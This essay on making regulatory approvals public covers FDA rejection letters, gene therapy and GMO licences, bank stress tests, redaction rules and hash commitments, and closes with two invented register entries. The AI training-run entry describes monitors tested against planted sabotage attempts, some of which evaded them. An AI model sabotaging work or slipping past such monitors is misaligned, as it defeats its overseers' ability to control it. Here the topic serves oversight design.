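Industry's main response was a petition that the law firm Covington & Burling filed in April 2026 for an unnamed drug company. According to *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026), the firm argued that at least 36 of 127 letters about unapproved drugs had revealed applications that nobody had publicly acknowledged. It said that competitors could learn for free what an applicant had spent months and a lot of money finding out, and that bad publicity might lead a company to abandon a drug it could have fixed. The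 firm asked the FDA to notify applicants and let them object before publishing a letter, as the agency already does when someone requests their records.

The complaint about the 36 applications is strong, because the agency appears to have broken its own rule. The complaint about redaction is weaker. According to the petition, the FDA had left "substantive deficiency information" in almost half the letters. A deficiency is a problem the agency found in an application, so redacting every one would remove the reasons for the decision. The petition's case is stronger for four letters that it said contained detailed and competitively sensitive information about clinical trials. Good Science Project's *FDA and Improved Transparency* replied that none of the petition's examples of confidential information made sense. Its author had sent a policy brief to Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner who began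 the releases.

A disclosure policy that depends on an agency's goodwill can evidently stop without an announcement. The FDA stopped publishing new complete response letters in April, confirmed this only in July, and released 14 more letters days later. RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* reported that the agency also planned a rule to end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential. By 12 November the agency appeared to have paused the releases again (Liu 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

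### What publication changed

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2015 comparison with letters written since the policy began, which would be the obvious way to measure the policy's effect. Baral's impression is that companies now disclose more, but she told BioSpace she had not seen a formal quantitative analysis.

Individual cases support her impression. Disc Medicine published its letter in February 2026 alongside its announcement of the refusal. Ascelia Pharma, which makes a contrast agent for liver scans, at first said only that the FDA wanted more clinical data and product documentation. PharmaVoice reported that Ascelia gave specifics and disputed some of the agency's criticisms days after the letter appeared. The FDA had objected that earlier results might have biased the doctors brought in to re-read the scans, and Ascelia replied that the doctors had never seen those results. Under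 the old system, investors might never have heard either argument.

Companies also have a legal reason to be more careful. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) warns that investors who sue could cite any discrepancy between a company's statement and the agency's letter.

Heavy redaction can undo the benefit of publishing a decision. The FDA's published letter to Galderma about a rival to Botox revealed little more than that an inspection had found deficiencies at a facility. Galderma's own announcement had already given more detail, including concerns about its analytical methods, so the company remained the public's main source.

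The policy may also have made private discussions less open. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, said companies were becoming guarded in meetings with the FDA because they worried about what would appear in the minutes (Eglovitch 2026, in *Expert*). Temkin argues that the releases are unlawful, and her account is hard to check because the meetings are private. But the concern is plausible, and it matters more for pathogens, where a panel depends on applicants to describe what could go wrong.

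### Does the drug case apply to pathogens and AI?

In pathogen reviews, as in drug reviews, the applicant and the reviewer are separate. A university can describe its flu experiment as safe and valuable, and the public cannot tell whether the federal panel agreed with its reasons or approved the work despite doubts. Universities have different incentives from drug companies because they have no shareholders to reassure, but they still have grants and a reputation to protect.

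An AI company is often both the applicant and the reviewer, so there may be no independent account to publish. An approval letter from its executives would not provide one, because they would also control the company's report. The equivalent of the FDA's letter would have to come from outside the company, as METR's reviews of Anthropic did when they revealed what the public report had left out about monitoring and research speed.

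The drug case applies more directly when a government reviews the model. Under the unpublished US framework, a developer could announce that federal experts had examined its model and imply that they found little wrong. Even if officials knew otherwise, their findings would be classified and the developer's account would go uncorrected.

Regulators could at least measure how much developers leave out of their public summaries. Lurie and colleagues did this for drug companies without publishing any letters, by comparing FDA rejection letters with the companies' announcements and reporting only totals. The European Commission's AI Office could do the same with the published summaries, because it receives developers' full explanations of why their risks are acceptable.

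AI developers have more to lose than drug makers from some disclosures. A company with a patent on its molecule can usually stop a rival from selling the same drug, whatever the rival reads in a refusal letter. A training method is harder to protect with a patent, because a competitor could use it without outsiders noticing. That is a reason to redact methods, but not to hide a company's conclusion that its safeguards were good enough.

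### Why refusals need separate treatment

Refused projects are easier to hide than approved ones, although other applicants could learn more from the refusals. *Who Owns the FDA's Thinking?* (2026) describes rejections as cases where a company wrongly predicted what the FDA wanted. Part of what competitors learn from these cases is the agency's standard, which never belonged to the applicant, though the petition counted such learning as free-riding.

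The case against publishing refusals is that doing so can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. A refusal may concern a fault that the applicant can fix, and a refusal letter lists the reviewer's criticisms without the applicant's answers. Galderma's shares fell by nearly 6% after it announced that it had been refused approval, although most of that harm presumably came from the refusal itself, not the published letter. Publication could also lead applicants to avoid the reviewer altogether.

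The European Medicines Agency must publish its reasons for refusing a drug, and it also publishes reports on applications that companies withdraw. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* counted 47 unsuccessful applications for new medicines between 2021 and 2025. The agency's experts issued negative opinions on 16, and companies withdrew the other 31 before an opinion. A disclosure rule that covered only formal refusals would have missed about two-thirds of these failures. Germany's regulator for vaccines and allergy treatments publishes its reasons for refusals but only the date of a withdrawal, according to *Therapy Allergen Ordinance (TAO)*.

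Drug companies continue to apply in Europe despite this publicity, but they can hardly ignore so large a market. Scientists with a risky experiment have more ways to avoid review. They could seek private money or go abroad, and under the July 2026 policy they write the first statement on whether their own proposal needs federal review. If a refusal would publicly link their names to a dangerous idea, some might describe the work as out of scope. Publishing the criterion that a proposal failed, without the scientist's name or the design, would reveal most of the reviewer's standard and remove most of that incentive.

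Inside an AI company there are no outside applicants to deter, but managers could avoid recording a refusal that the company would have to publish. They might write "more testing needed" instead of "no", or drop a project before formal review.

### Delay, redaction or neither

Commercial confidentiality justifies delaying publication of a decision when the confidential information will soon stop being sensitive. If the information will stay sensitive, it can be redacted, provided readers can still follow the decision without it. Neither delay nor redaction is justified when the commercial harm would come from people learning what the reviewer thought.

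| Commercial reason for secrecy | Best response | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A launch date or an unannounced product | Delay | The secret expires at launch |
| An unpublished idea or a pending patent application | Delay until the award or the patent filing | Rivals can no longer easily take the credit or the invention |
| Training methods, data sources or manufacturing processes | Redaction | They may stay valuable for years, and a summary can usually replace them |
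| Exact computing power or cost | Redaction, or a broad range | Readers rarely need the precise figure |
| Bad publicity or a lower share price | Neither | The harm comes from the reviewer's findings, not from a rival using a secret |
| Competitors learning the reviewer's standard | Neither | The standard belongs to the reviewer |
| The staff time that redaction takes | Neither, though it may limit how much an agency can publish | A short rationale written for publication needs few cuts |

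Delaying disclosure becomes harder to defend once the work begins, because other people are then bearing the risk. An AI developer that uses a powerful new model internally for months has a good commercial reason to hide the model's name and launch date. It has a much weaker reason to hide that it is running a model more dangerous than any it has disclosed, and that its executives accepted those dangers, since rivals have probably guessed this already.

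## How could approvals be published without giving away dangerous or proprietary details?

Regulators in Australia and the United Kingdom already publish their reasons for approving individual experiments, including some with altered flu viruses, and NIH debated gene therapy trials in public for decades. Bank supervisors, by contrast, keep most of their findings secret. Each of these schemes has failed in ways that a system for pathogens or AI models would need to avoid.

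### Gene therapy reviews in open meetings

Gene therapy puts genetic material into a patient's cells, often using a disabled virus to carry it. NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in 1974 in response to concern among scientists and the public about gene splicing, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014). By 1990, a subcommittee and then the full RAC reviewed every gene therapy experiment on people before the NIH director approved it, according to a Federal Register notice (1996). NIH also published the committee's minutes. The March 1997 minutes cover trials in healthy volunteers and public comments on one numbered protocol.

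The FDA reviewed the same trials in private. In 1995 an advisory group led by Inder Verma of the Salk Institute recommended that the FDA not treat gene therapy protocols as proprietary either, according to The Pink Sheet's *Gene therapy protocols should not be subject to proprietary restraints*. The FDA still kept its reviews confidential.

Being open about research plans did not ensure that researchers disclosed their results. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, and NIH then learned that researchers in similar trials had failed to report hundreds of serious side effects on time. NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects* describes the working group that spent four months in 2000 considering whether its oversight and public discussion of these trials were still appropriate.

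The RAC gradually lost its power and most of its cases. NIH gave up its authority to approve trials in 1997, after which the committee could only advise. As scientists learned more about the risks, the RAC selected as few as 20% of protocols for public review, according to the National Academies' *Evolution of Oversight of Emerging Clinical Research*. BioCentury's *NIH to reduce RAC's role* reported that Francis Collins agreed to restrict public review further after the Institute of Medicine called the layers of oversight "overlapping and arguably redundant". NIH ended the case reviews in 2019.

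NIH credited the RAC's transparency with "enabling public acceptance" of gene technology, though it was judging its own committee. Gene therapy protocols are also safer to discuss than pathogen experiments, because they would not help anyone start an epidemic. But NIH ended the reviews because it thought other bodies were already doing the work, not because the reviews had given away dangerous or valuable secrets.

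### Australia's published flu licence

Australia's Gene Technology Regulator licenses clinical and field trials of genetically modified organisms. In 2025 it allowed the company Doherty Clinical Trials to infect healthy volunteers with laboratory-made seasonal flu viruses to test vaccines and drugs.

The regulator's office published its draft reasoning before the decision, as OGTR's *Risk Assessment and Risk Management Plan (consultation version)* (2024). Australian law gives the public at least 30 days to comment on such drafts, or 50 if the regulator thinks the work may pose a significant risk. OGTR's *Summary of the Risk Assessment and Risk Management Plan* (2025) then announced the approval. Up to 150 volunteers would take part over five years in a ward in East Melbourne and isolate for seven days after infection. The regulator rated the risk as negligible to moderate, mainly because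 the viruses would be no more harmful than strains already circulating, the volunteers would be isolated while contagious, and staff would wear protective equipment. A virologist who doubted that the viruses were that mild could see from the summary that the approval depended on it, and could read the longer argument in OGTR's *Risk Assessment and Risk Management Plan* (2025). The office also published the terms of the approval, in OGTR's *DIR 210 licence conditions* (2025).

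An applicant to Australia's gene technology regulator must tell it everything relevant but can ask it to keep trade secrets and other valuable information confidential. OGTR's *Overview of gene technology regulation in Australia* (2021) explains that the regulator may refuse when the public interest in releasing the information outweighs the applicant's likely loss. Even if it agrees, the experts and agencies it consults can see the confidential material, and officials who leak it risk two years in prison.

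Locations of field trials get less protection. The regulator must disclose them unless disclosure would probably cause significant damage to people, the environment or property. Soon after this test took effect, companies and universities asked to keep 87 sites secret. The acting regulator rejected every request because no applicant had supplied evidence of likely damage, according to Just Food's *Australia GM trial sites to be made public after secrecy applications dismissed*.

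Damage did eventually happen in July 2011, when two Greenpeace volunteers climbed the fence of a government research farm and cut down a trial of modified wheat. Farmonline's *Greenpeace will keep fighting GM* reported that the attack delayed the research by about a year and that Greenpeace paid $280,000 in reparations. Publishing a trial's location makes this kind of attack easier. But The Canberra Times' *GM crop destroyers given suspended sentences* reported that the protest arose because CSIRO, the national science agency running the trial, had refused to release documents it considered commercially confidential.

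Australia is less open about the experiments most like the disputed flu projects. OGTR's *What we've approved* lists licences for contained laboratory work, but the law requires the regulator to consult the public only on releases into the environment, so a ferret experiment inside a laboratory would not need a published draft. Follow-up is also harder to see. OGTR's *Freedom of information disclosure log* shows that someone had to formally request the reports that licence holders file on commercial canola and cotton.

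### Britain's embryo editing licence

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the UK's fertility regulator, licenses research on human embryos. On 14 January 2016 its licence committee considered a request by Kathy Niakan of the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit embryos' genes. The committee approved it, and HFEA announced the country's first such licence on 1 February, as Medical Xpress' *Britain allows first genetic modification of embryos* (2016) reported. HFEA released the minutes and an inspection report with the announcement.

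HFEA's *Licence Committee minutes* (2016) contain the kind of rationale that HHS withheld for the flu projects. The committee named its four members, declared no conflicts of interest and listed the papers they had read. One outside reviewer had suggested an alternative, silencing genes with RNA interference, which blocks a gene's messages and leaves its DNA unchanged. The committee explained that CRISPR, the editing tool Niakan wanted to use, had proved highly efficient and well targeted in other studies. For the flu projects, ASPR reported only that no equally effective and safer method existed.

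The HFEA published the two outside reviewers' objections but not their names. One reviewer could not support the research, partly because Niakan might not get enough embryos at the right stage. The HFEA's staff replied that this was a question of feasibility and did not necessarily affect whether the research met the legal test of being necessary or desirable. The inspection report named several genes the team intended to study and described unpublished findings. NIH had said it needed to protect this kind of competitive information. Niakan's team still published its results on the first of those genes in *Nature* in 2017.

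The minutes also showed that the HFEA's guidance was that ethics approval should come before a licence, but the ethics committee had at first told Niakan to get the licence before applying for ethics approval. The HFEA settled this by banning any gene editing until the committee agreed. UKPOL's *Robert Flello* (2016) records an MP questioning the government about the ethical approval, and a health minister confirming that the law did not require it before a licence.

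Embryo editing carries little risk of deliberate misuse, so Britain's registers of genetically modified organisms are a closer comparison for pathogens. For work inside laboratories, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, must enter new notifications within 14 days and keep them on the register until ten years after the work ends, according to HSE's *The Public Register*. Each entry gives the purpose of the work and the characteristics of the organism. For releases outside the laboratory, *Part VI Genetically Modified Organisms* (1992) requires the register to include the location, the purpose and the results of environmental risk assessments.

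One recent entry concerns a vaccine trial in turkeys. Defra's *Information about the release application to be included on the public register* describes a turkey herpes virus carrying one gene from H5N1 bird flu and one from another poultry disease. A specialist can tell from this what sort of organism it is without its genetic sequence. The government's scientific advisers published their own opinion in ACRE's *Advice on an application for deliberate release of a GMO* (2026).

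Under the older UK rules in *Disclosure of Information Notified and Publicity*, if an applicant withdrew a notification for any reason, the regulator could not disclose any of its contents. An applicant who expected a refusal could therefore prevent disclosure by withdrawing the notification.

### Bank examiners and stress tests

US bank examiners rate each bank and list the faults it must fix, but these ratings and findings are confidential by law, and a bank may not publish even its own. Supervisors fear that news of a bad rating would make depositors rush to withdraw their money, which could cause the bank to fail.

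Stress tests are the exception. The Federal Reserve estimates how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession and publishes the results by name. It first did so in May 2009, during the financial crisis, when it found that 10 of 19 large banks needed a combined total of about $75 billion more capital. Many economists think publishing the results calmed investors, who had feared worse.

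Confidential supervision failed to prevent the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. The next month, the Federal Reserve disclosed that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Depositors had not known about them. Publishing the findings might have forced the bank to fix its problems earlier, or it might have started the run sooner.

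Reviewers of pathogen research and AI models have a similar reason for secrecy only while a weakness can still be exploited. Publishing a panel's doubts about a flu experiment would not make the virus escape, but describing a gap in a company's monitoring could help someone exploit it. Secrecy about a weakness should therefore end soon after it is fixed.

The Federal Reserve also kept parts of its stress test models secret, so that banks could not arrange their portfolios to pass. Banks complained that they could not check the results, and in October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the models for comment. It could do this partly because it can test banks against a new hypothetical recession every year. An AI evaluator could likewise publish its method and replace the test questions.

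### Criteria published in advance

Publishing approval criteria before a case arrives stops reviewers from inventing a standard to fit the answer they want. It also lets applicants plan. General criteria reveal almost nothing about a particular experiment or model.

Reviewers can evade published criteria by making them so vague that any decision fits. The phrase "reasonably anticipated" in the P3CO framework had some of this weakness. Better criteria would include invented examples of cases that meet them and cases that don't. Reviewers could also quietly rewrite a criterion after a difficult case, so each decision should cite the version in force. It should also give a separate finding on each criterion.

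### A register of every review

A register shows how often reviewers reject applications and lets outsiders compare similar cases. To be complete, it has to number applications when they arrive, not when reviewers decide on them. If applications 14 and 16 have outcomes and 15 does not, anyone can ask what happened to 15. An applicant could still withdraw application 15, but the register would show the withdrawal.

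The easiest way to avoid being listed in a register is never to apply. The ITPRB may audit up to 25% of scientists' statements that their own work is out of scope. If it audited that many at random and recognised every false statement, each false statement would have a 25% chance of being detected, and a laboratory that made four would have about a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of being caught at least once. The register could also list these statements, each with a sentence of explanation, so that outside scientists could notice mistakes in the ones that weren't audited.

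A laboratory could split a risky project into parts that look harmless, which is harder to stop. Linking all of its entries would help, but a list of everything it holds might also be useful to a thief.

### A public summary and a full record for cleared readers

Courts often have to let one company's advisers examine a rival's secrets. The British Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Clare Mary Joan Spottiswoode CBE v Nexans France S.A.S. & Others* (2024), a dispute involving a cable maker, created an inner and an outer "confidentiality ring", groups of approved readers with access to different documents. A pathogen agency could similarly show a full risk assessment to a dozen cleared scientists but show the applicants' account of possible misuse to only three of them.

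Confidential access can be useless if the readers cannot work properly with the material. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Competition Appeal Tribunal rules that use of data rooms is lawful* (2013) describes a ruling on rooms where a regulator let companies' outside advisers see confidential data. The tribunal accepted the rooms but objected to excessive restrictions. Advisers had to be able to take full notes, discuss the material with each other and test the regulator's economic models. An AI evaluator who may read a company's safety argument but not rerun the calculations faces a similar restriction.

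A reviewer could also choose friendly readers or forbid them to speak. Someone else should therefore appoint the readers, who should publish whether a careful person would reach a different conclusion from the full record than from the summary. For example, a cleared reader of Anthropic's August report could have said that its phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" obscured how close the estimate was.

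### Redactions that someone else judges

Applicants want to hide too much, and reviewers may want to hide their own mistakes, so neither should have the final say on redactions. UK regulators give part of this job to a procedural officer who did not work on the case. *Summary of Procedural Officer decisions 2020 1 and 2020 2* (2020), from the energy regulator Ofgem, describes a dispute in which a company argued that others could use a tender letter against it in future bidding, while the staff on the case saw no credible risk of harm. The officer said he would overrule the staff only for a clear and obvious error or an otherwise unreasonable decision, so he is a weak check on ordinary misjudgements.

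Applicants can also overwhelm whoever judges their requests by asking for hundreds of redactions. A regulator can discourage this by limiting the reasons it accepts. Ofgem's *Appendix 12 Redaction Policy* (2025) lists confidential information, commercially sensitive information and risks to national security. The Australian regulator puts the burden of proof on the applicant, as the 87 refusals show, but the law protects disputed information until the applicant has run out of appeals. A long appeal could therefore keep details of a two-year experiment secret until the experiment is over.

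Each cut should leave a visible mark showing its length, category and expiry date. Readers learn far more from "Training method, 120 words, until January 2029" than from a black box. A reviewer could still hide an embarrassing doubt by labelling it "security", so the independent judge needs to read the passage as well as the label. In *Procedural Officer Decision 2021* (2021), from the UK's competition authority, a company argued that its proposed cuts did not detract from the decision's legal or economic analysis. The judge could usefully apply the same test, and should require a summary in place of any cut that would remove a step in the reasoning.

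### Automatic release after a set time

Commercial secrets lose their value over time, but agency staff have little reason to look for those that no longer need protection. Australia's regulator can cancel a confidentiality declaration when the information no longer qualifies, but it has to decide to do so. With an expiry date, the agency would instead have to act to keep the information secret.

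It is often best to release withheld details when a particular event happens. A grant applicant's idea can be disclosed when the paper appears, an AI model's name on launch day, and a software vulnerability some weeks after the patch. Fixed dates are still useful as a fallback, because an applicant might never publish and a company might never launch the model.

Agencies can evade expiry dates by granting themselves extensions in bulk. The US government automatically declassifies many records after 25 years, but agencies can exempt several broad categories. Extensions should therefore require a new written reason for each item and the consent of the person who judges redactions.

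The release date for passages that describe dangerous methods should trigger a new assessment, not automatic publication. Lewis and colleagues warned that some information becomes more hazardous as techniques get cheaper.

### A fingerprint of the full record

A reviewer who releases a record years later could have edited it in the meantime to make it look better. A cryptographic hash function guards against this by turning a file of any length into a short string that acts as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a string of 64 characters. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of that string from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

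On the day of the decision, the agency publishes the fingerprint and keeps the file. When it later releases the file, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check that the two match. The agency reveals nothing in the meantime, provided that nobody can guess the contents. Guessing is a real problem for short records. If a ten-member panel fingerprinted only its number of yes votes, an outsider could try all eleven possibilities in a moment. The agency should therefore join a long random number r to the record m and publish

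c = SHA-256(r followed by m)

It keeps r secret until it releases m.

A single fingerprint for a whole record is awkward when its parts will be released at different times. The agency can instead divide the record into, for example, eight parts and fingerprint each one together with its own random number. It then fingerprints the eight fingerprints in pairs to get four, pairs those to get two, and combines the two into one, which it publishes. To prove that a single part is genuine, the agency releases that part, its random number and three neighbouring fingerprints, one from each level. The other seven parts stay secret.

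The method proves only that a file has not changed. Reviewers can still lie in the original, leave out a dissent, or publish fingerprints of two versions and open the more flattering one. They can also claim to have lost the file or the random number. Limiting each register number to one fingerprint would solve the problem of two versions, and giving an outside archive an encrypted copy would solve the problem of lost files or numbers. A dissenting reviewer could also publish a fingerprint of their own objection to prove later when they wrote it.

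### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

*Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) proposed an independent US agency that would cover pathogen research regardless of who funds it. The agency would publish as much of its process and its rationale for individual decisions as privacy, proprietary information and security allow. This goes well beyond the ITPRB's annual report, but agencies already claim to publish as much as they safely can. The rule would have little effect unless someone independent judged the redactions.

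The secrecy of the US framework has prompted most of the recent ideas for AI. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* criticized the June order for not requiring unclassified summaries for Congress or giving GAO a role. IAPS, a think tank, pointed out that the order left open how the government would decide which models to cover.

In October 2026 the policy researcher Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposed a more detailed fix in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*. The NSA helps write the classified tests and also decides which models meet the threshold, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. Liu would have federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do the testing. Their staff already do classified work, and the AI companies do not fund them.

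The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) also sets out the plan in full. A centre would give each standard one of three verdicts: "exceeds threshold", "undetermined" or "does not exceed threshold". The NSA director would still decide. Liu estimates that 15 to 30 evaluations a year would cost roughly $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that.

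Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get models early. Partners might have to show that they protect critical infrastructure, can keep the model secure and will log how they use it. A developer's customers could be chosen, but not because they are customers. Liu cites as a warning the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a government partnership with industry that started in 2021 without clear membership criteria. Its first members were mostly large technology and security companies, and advisers to the responsible agency later asked it to explain how others could join.

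The criteria would let a hospital network see whether it qualified, and the "undetermined" verdict would keep testers from forcing an uncertain result into a yes or no. But the test reports would be classified, and the plan does not call for a public list of the models reviewed. The research centres would be independent of developers but not of the Defense Department, which pays them and includes the NSA. A register listing each review's date and outcome once the model is on sale would give away very little by comparison.

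### A register entry for a flu project

Suppose a university wants to study how well current vaccines protect against recent bird flu viruses. Its scientists would use a weakened strain, but some of the changes they want to examine might help it escape immunity, so a federal panel has to review the project. Everything in this entry is invented.

| Item | Public entry | Withheld annex, and when it opens |
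|---|---|---|
| Number and dates | P-27-014. Received 11 January 2027, decided 14 April. Work may start on 14 May | Nothing |
| Project | Vaccine protection against H5 flu viruses from poultry, studied in a weakened strain. University and lead scientist named | The changes to be tested. Reassessed when the paper appears |
| Outcome | Yes with conditions, by 8 votes to 2 | Nothing |
| Conditions | High containment. Stop and report within 24 hours if any altered virus grows more than 10 times better than the original | Security arrangements. Reassessed every five years |
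| Rationale | Harmless particles carrying only the flu surface protein can show whether antibodies still bind, so the scientists must use these first. They cannot show whether a changed virus still grows, so a few changes need live virus | Early results. Open when the paper appears |
| Accident risk | Between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100,000 that someone outside the laboratory is infected | Detailed accident calculations. Open in one year, without security details |
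| Misuse risk | Low, because the techniques are already in print | The applicants' account of possible misuse. Reassessed every five years |
| Dissent | Two members thought that the harmless particles would answer enough of the question | Who dissented. Does not open |
| Panel | Nine names with their fields, and one field without a name | The tenth name, withheld after a documented threat. Reassessed yearly |
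| Redactions | Seven, all approved by an independent officer | Their text |
| Integrity | Fingerprint of the full record | The random numbers. Each opens with its part |

The public title names the type of virus and the purpose, which university committees already disclose. Southern Research's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Minutes for April 9 2026* (2026), for example, describe flu viruses built from six segments of a laboratory strain and two from bird flu, with weakening mutations. The exact changes to the virus stay in the annex because a rival could test them first, and because a list of changes worth testing could help someone defeat a vaccine. The commercial reason ends with publication but the safety reason may not, so the passage is reassessed rather than released automatically.

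The entry appears when the agency decides, because by then the scientists have their grant and rivals can gain less from the idea. The 30-day wait before work starts gives a virologist time to argue, as two panel members did, that the harmless particles would be enough. An emergency project could start at once, but its entry would have to say so.

Publishing the accident risk as a range is more honest than giving a single figure, and it still gives outsiders something specific to challenge. The stopping rule is public because NIAID once accidentally dropped a similar limit from a grant. If the panel removed this one, readers could see the change.

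Before publishing, the officer would compare the entry with the university's biosafety minutes to check whether the two together revealed the withheld changes. If the panel had refused the project, the entry would give only the number, the dates, "influenza" and the criterion the project failed, without naming the university or the scientist.

### A register entry for a training run

An AI company usually reviews its own plans, so someone outside the company has to keep the register. California's Office of Emergency Services would be a natural choice because it already receives developers' summaries of the risks from internal use, but legislators would have to make such records public. In a hypothetical example, a developer called Larkfield wants to start a large reinforcement learning run, and the register requires an entry within 30 days of the decision.

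| Item | Public entry | Withheld annex, and when it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Number and dates | M-27-003. Decided 22 March 2027, training began 2 April, published 20 April | Planned launch date. Opens at launch or after two years |
| Run | Expected to produce a model more capable than any Larkfield has disclosed | Model name, opens at launch. Methods and data, reassessed after five years |
| Computing power | More than 10^27 operations | Exact figure. Opens after two years |
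| Outcome | Yes for the first third of the run, then a new decision. Approved by the chief executive and the head of safety | Nothing |
| Conditions | Only 40 named testers may use the model. Stop if monitors catch fewer than 90% of planted sabotage attempts | Testers' names. Do not open |
| Evidence | Monitors caught 188 of 200 planted attempts, or 94%. The true rate is probably between 90% and 97% | The 12 missed attempts. Open 90 days after the repair, and reassessed after one year if there is none |
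| Rationale | The model should stay below Larkfield's cyberattack threshold during the first third. The executives also gave some weight to a rival's similar plans | Test questions. Open when Larkfield retires the test |
| Dissent | One safety researcher wanted the monitors repaired before training began | The researcher's name. Opens only with their consent |
| Outside reader | An evaluator found the summary fair, but considered the missed attempts more serious than the 94% figure suggests | The evaluator's full report. Opens with the missed attempts |
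| Integrity | Fingerprint of the full record | The random numbers. Each opens with its part |

Larkfield can withhold the model's name and launch date, which would help competitors and have no bearing on the danger. It cannot hide the training run itself, so competitors learn that a more capable model is coming, but they would expect that of any leading developer. The computing power is given as a lower limit because the exact figure would help rivals estimate costs.

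The range beside the 94% matters more than the figure itself because it reaches down to the stopping point of 90%. The range is the usual margin of error for a sample of 200. It lets a reader see why Larkfield approved only a third of the run, and the reader might reasonably side with the researcher who wanted the monitors repaired first. Publishing only "Monitors exceeded our threshold" would have been accurate but far less informative.

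Larkfield has to withhold the 12 missed attempts because they amount to instructions for evading its monitors. Readers can't judge how serious they were, so the outside evaluator judges that instead. The one-year reassessment prevents Larkfield from keeping the failures secret forever by never fixing them.

A company would most like to remove the mention of a rival's plans, since it suggests that competition influenced a safety decision. It contains no trade secret, so the redaction rules would not let the company remove it. Larkfield's executives might still leave it out of the original record, and a fingerprint would not reveal that. The evaluator might find out, but only by interviewing the people who made the decision.
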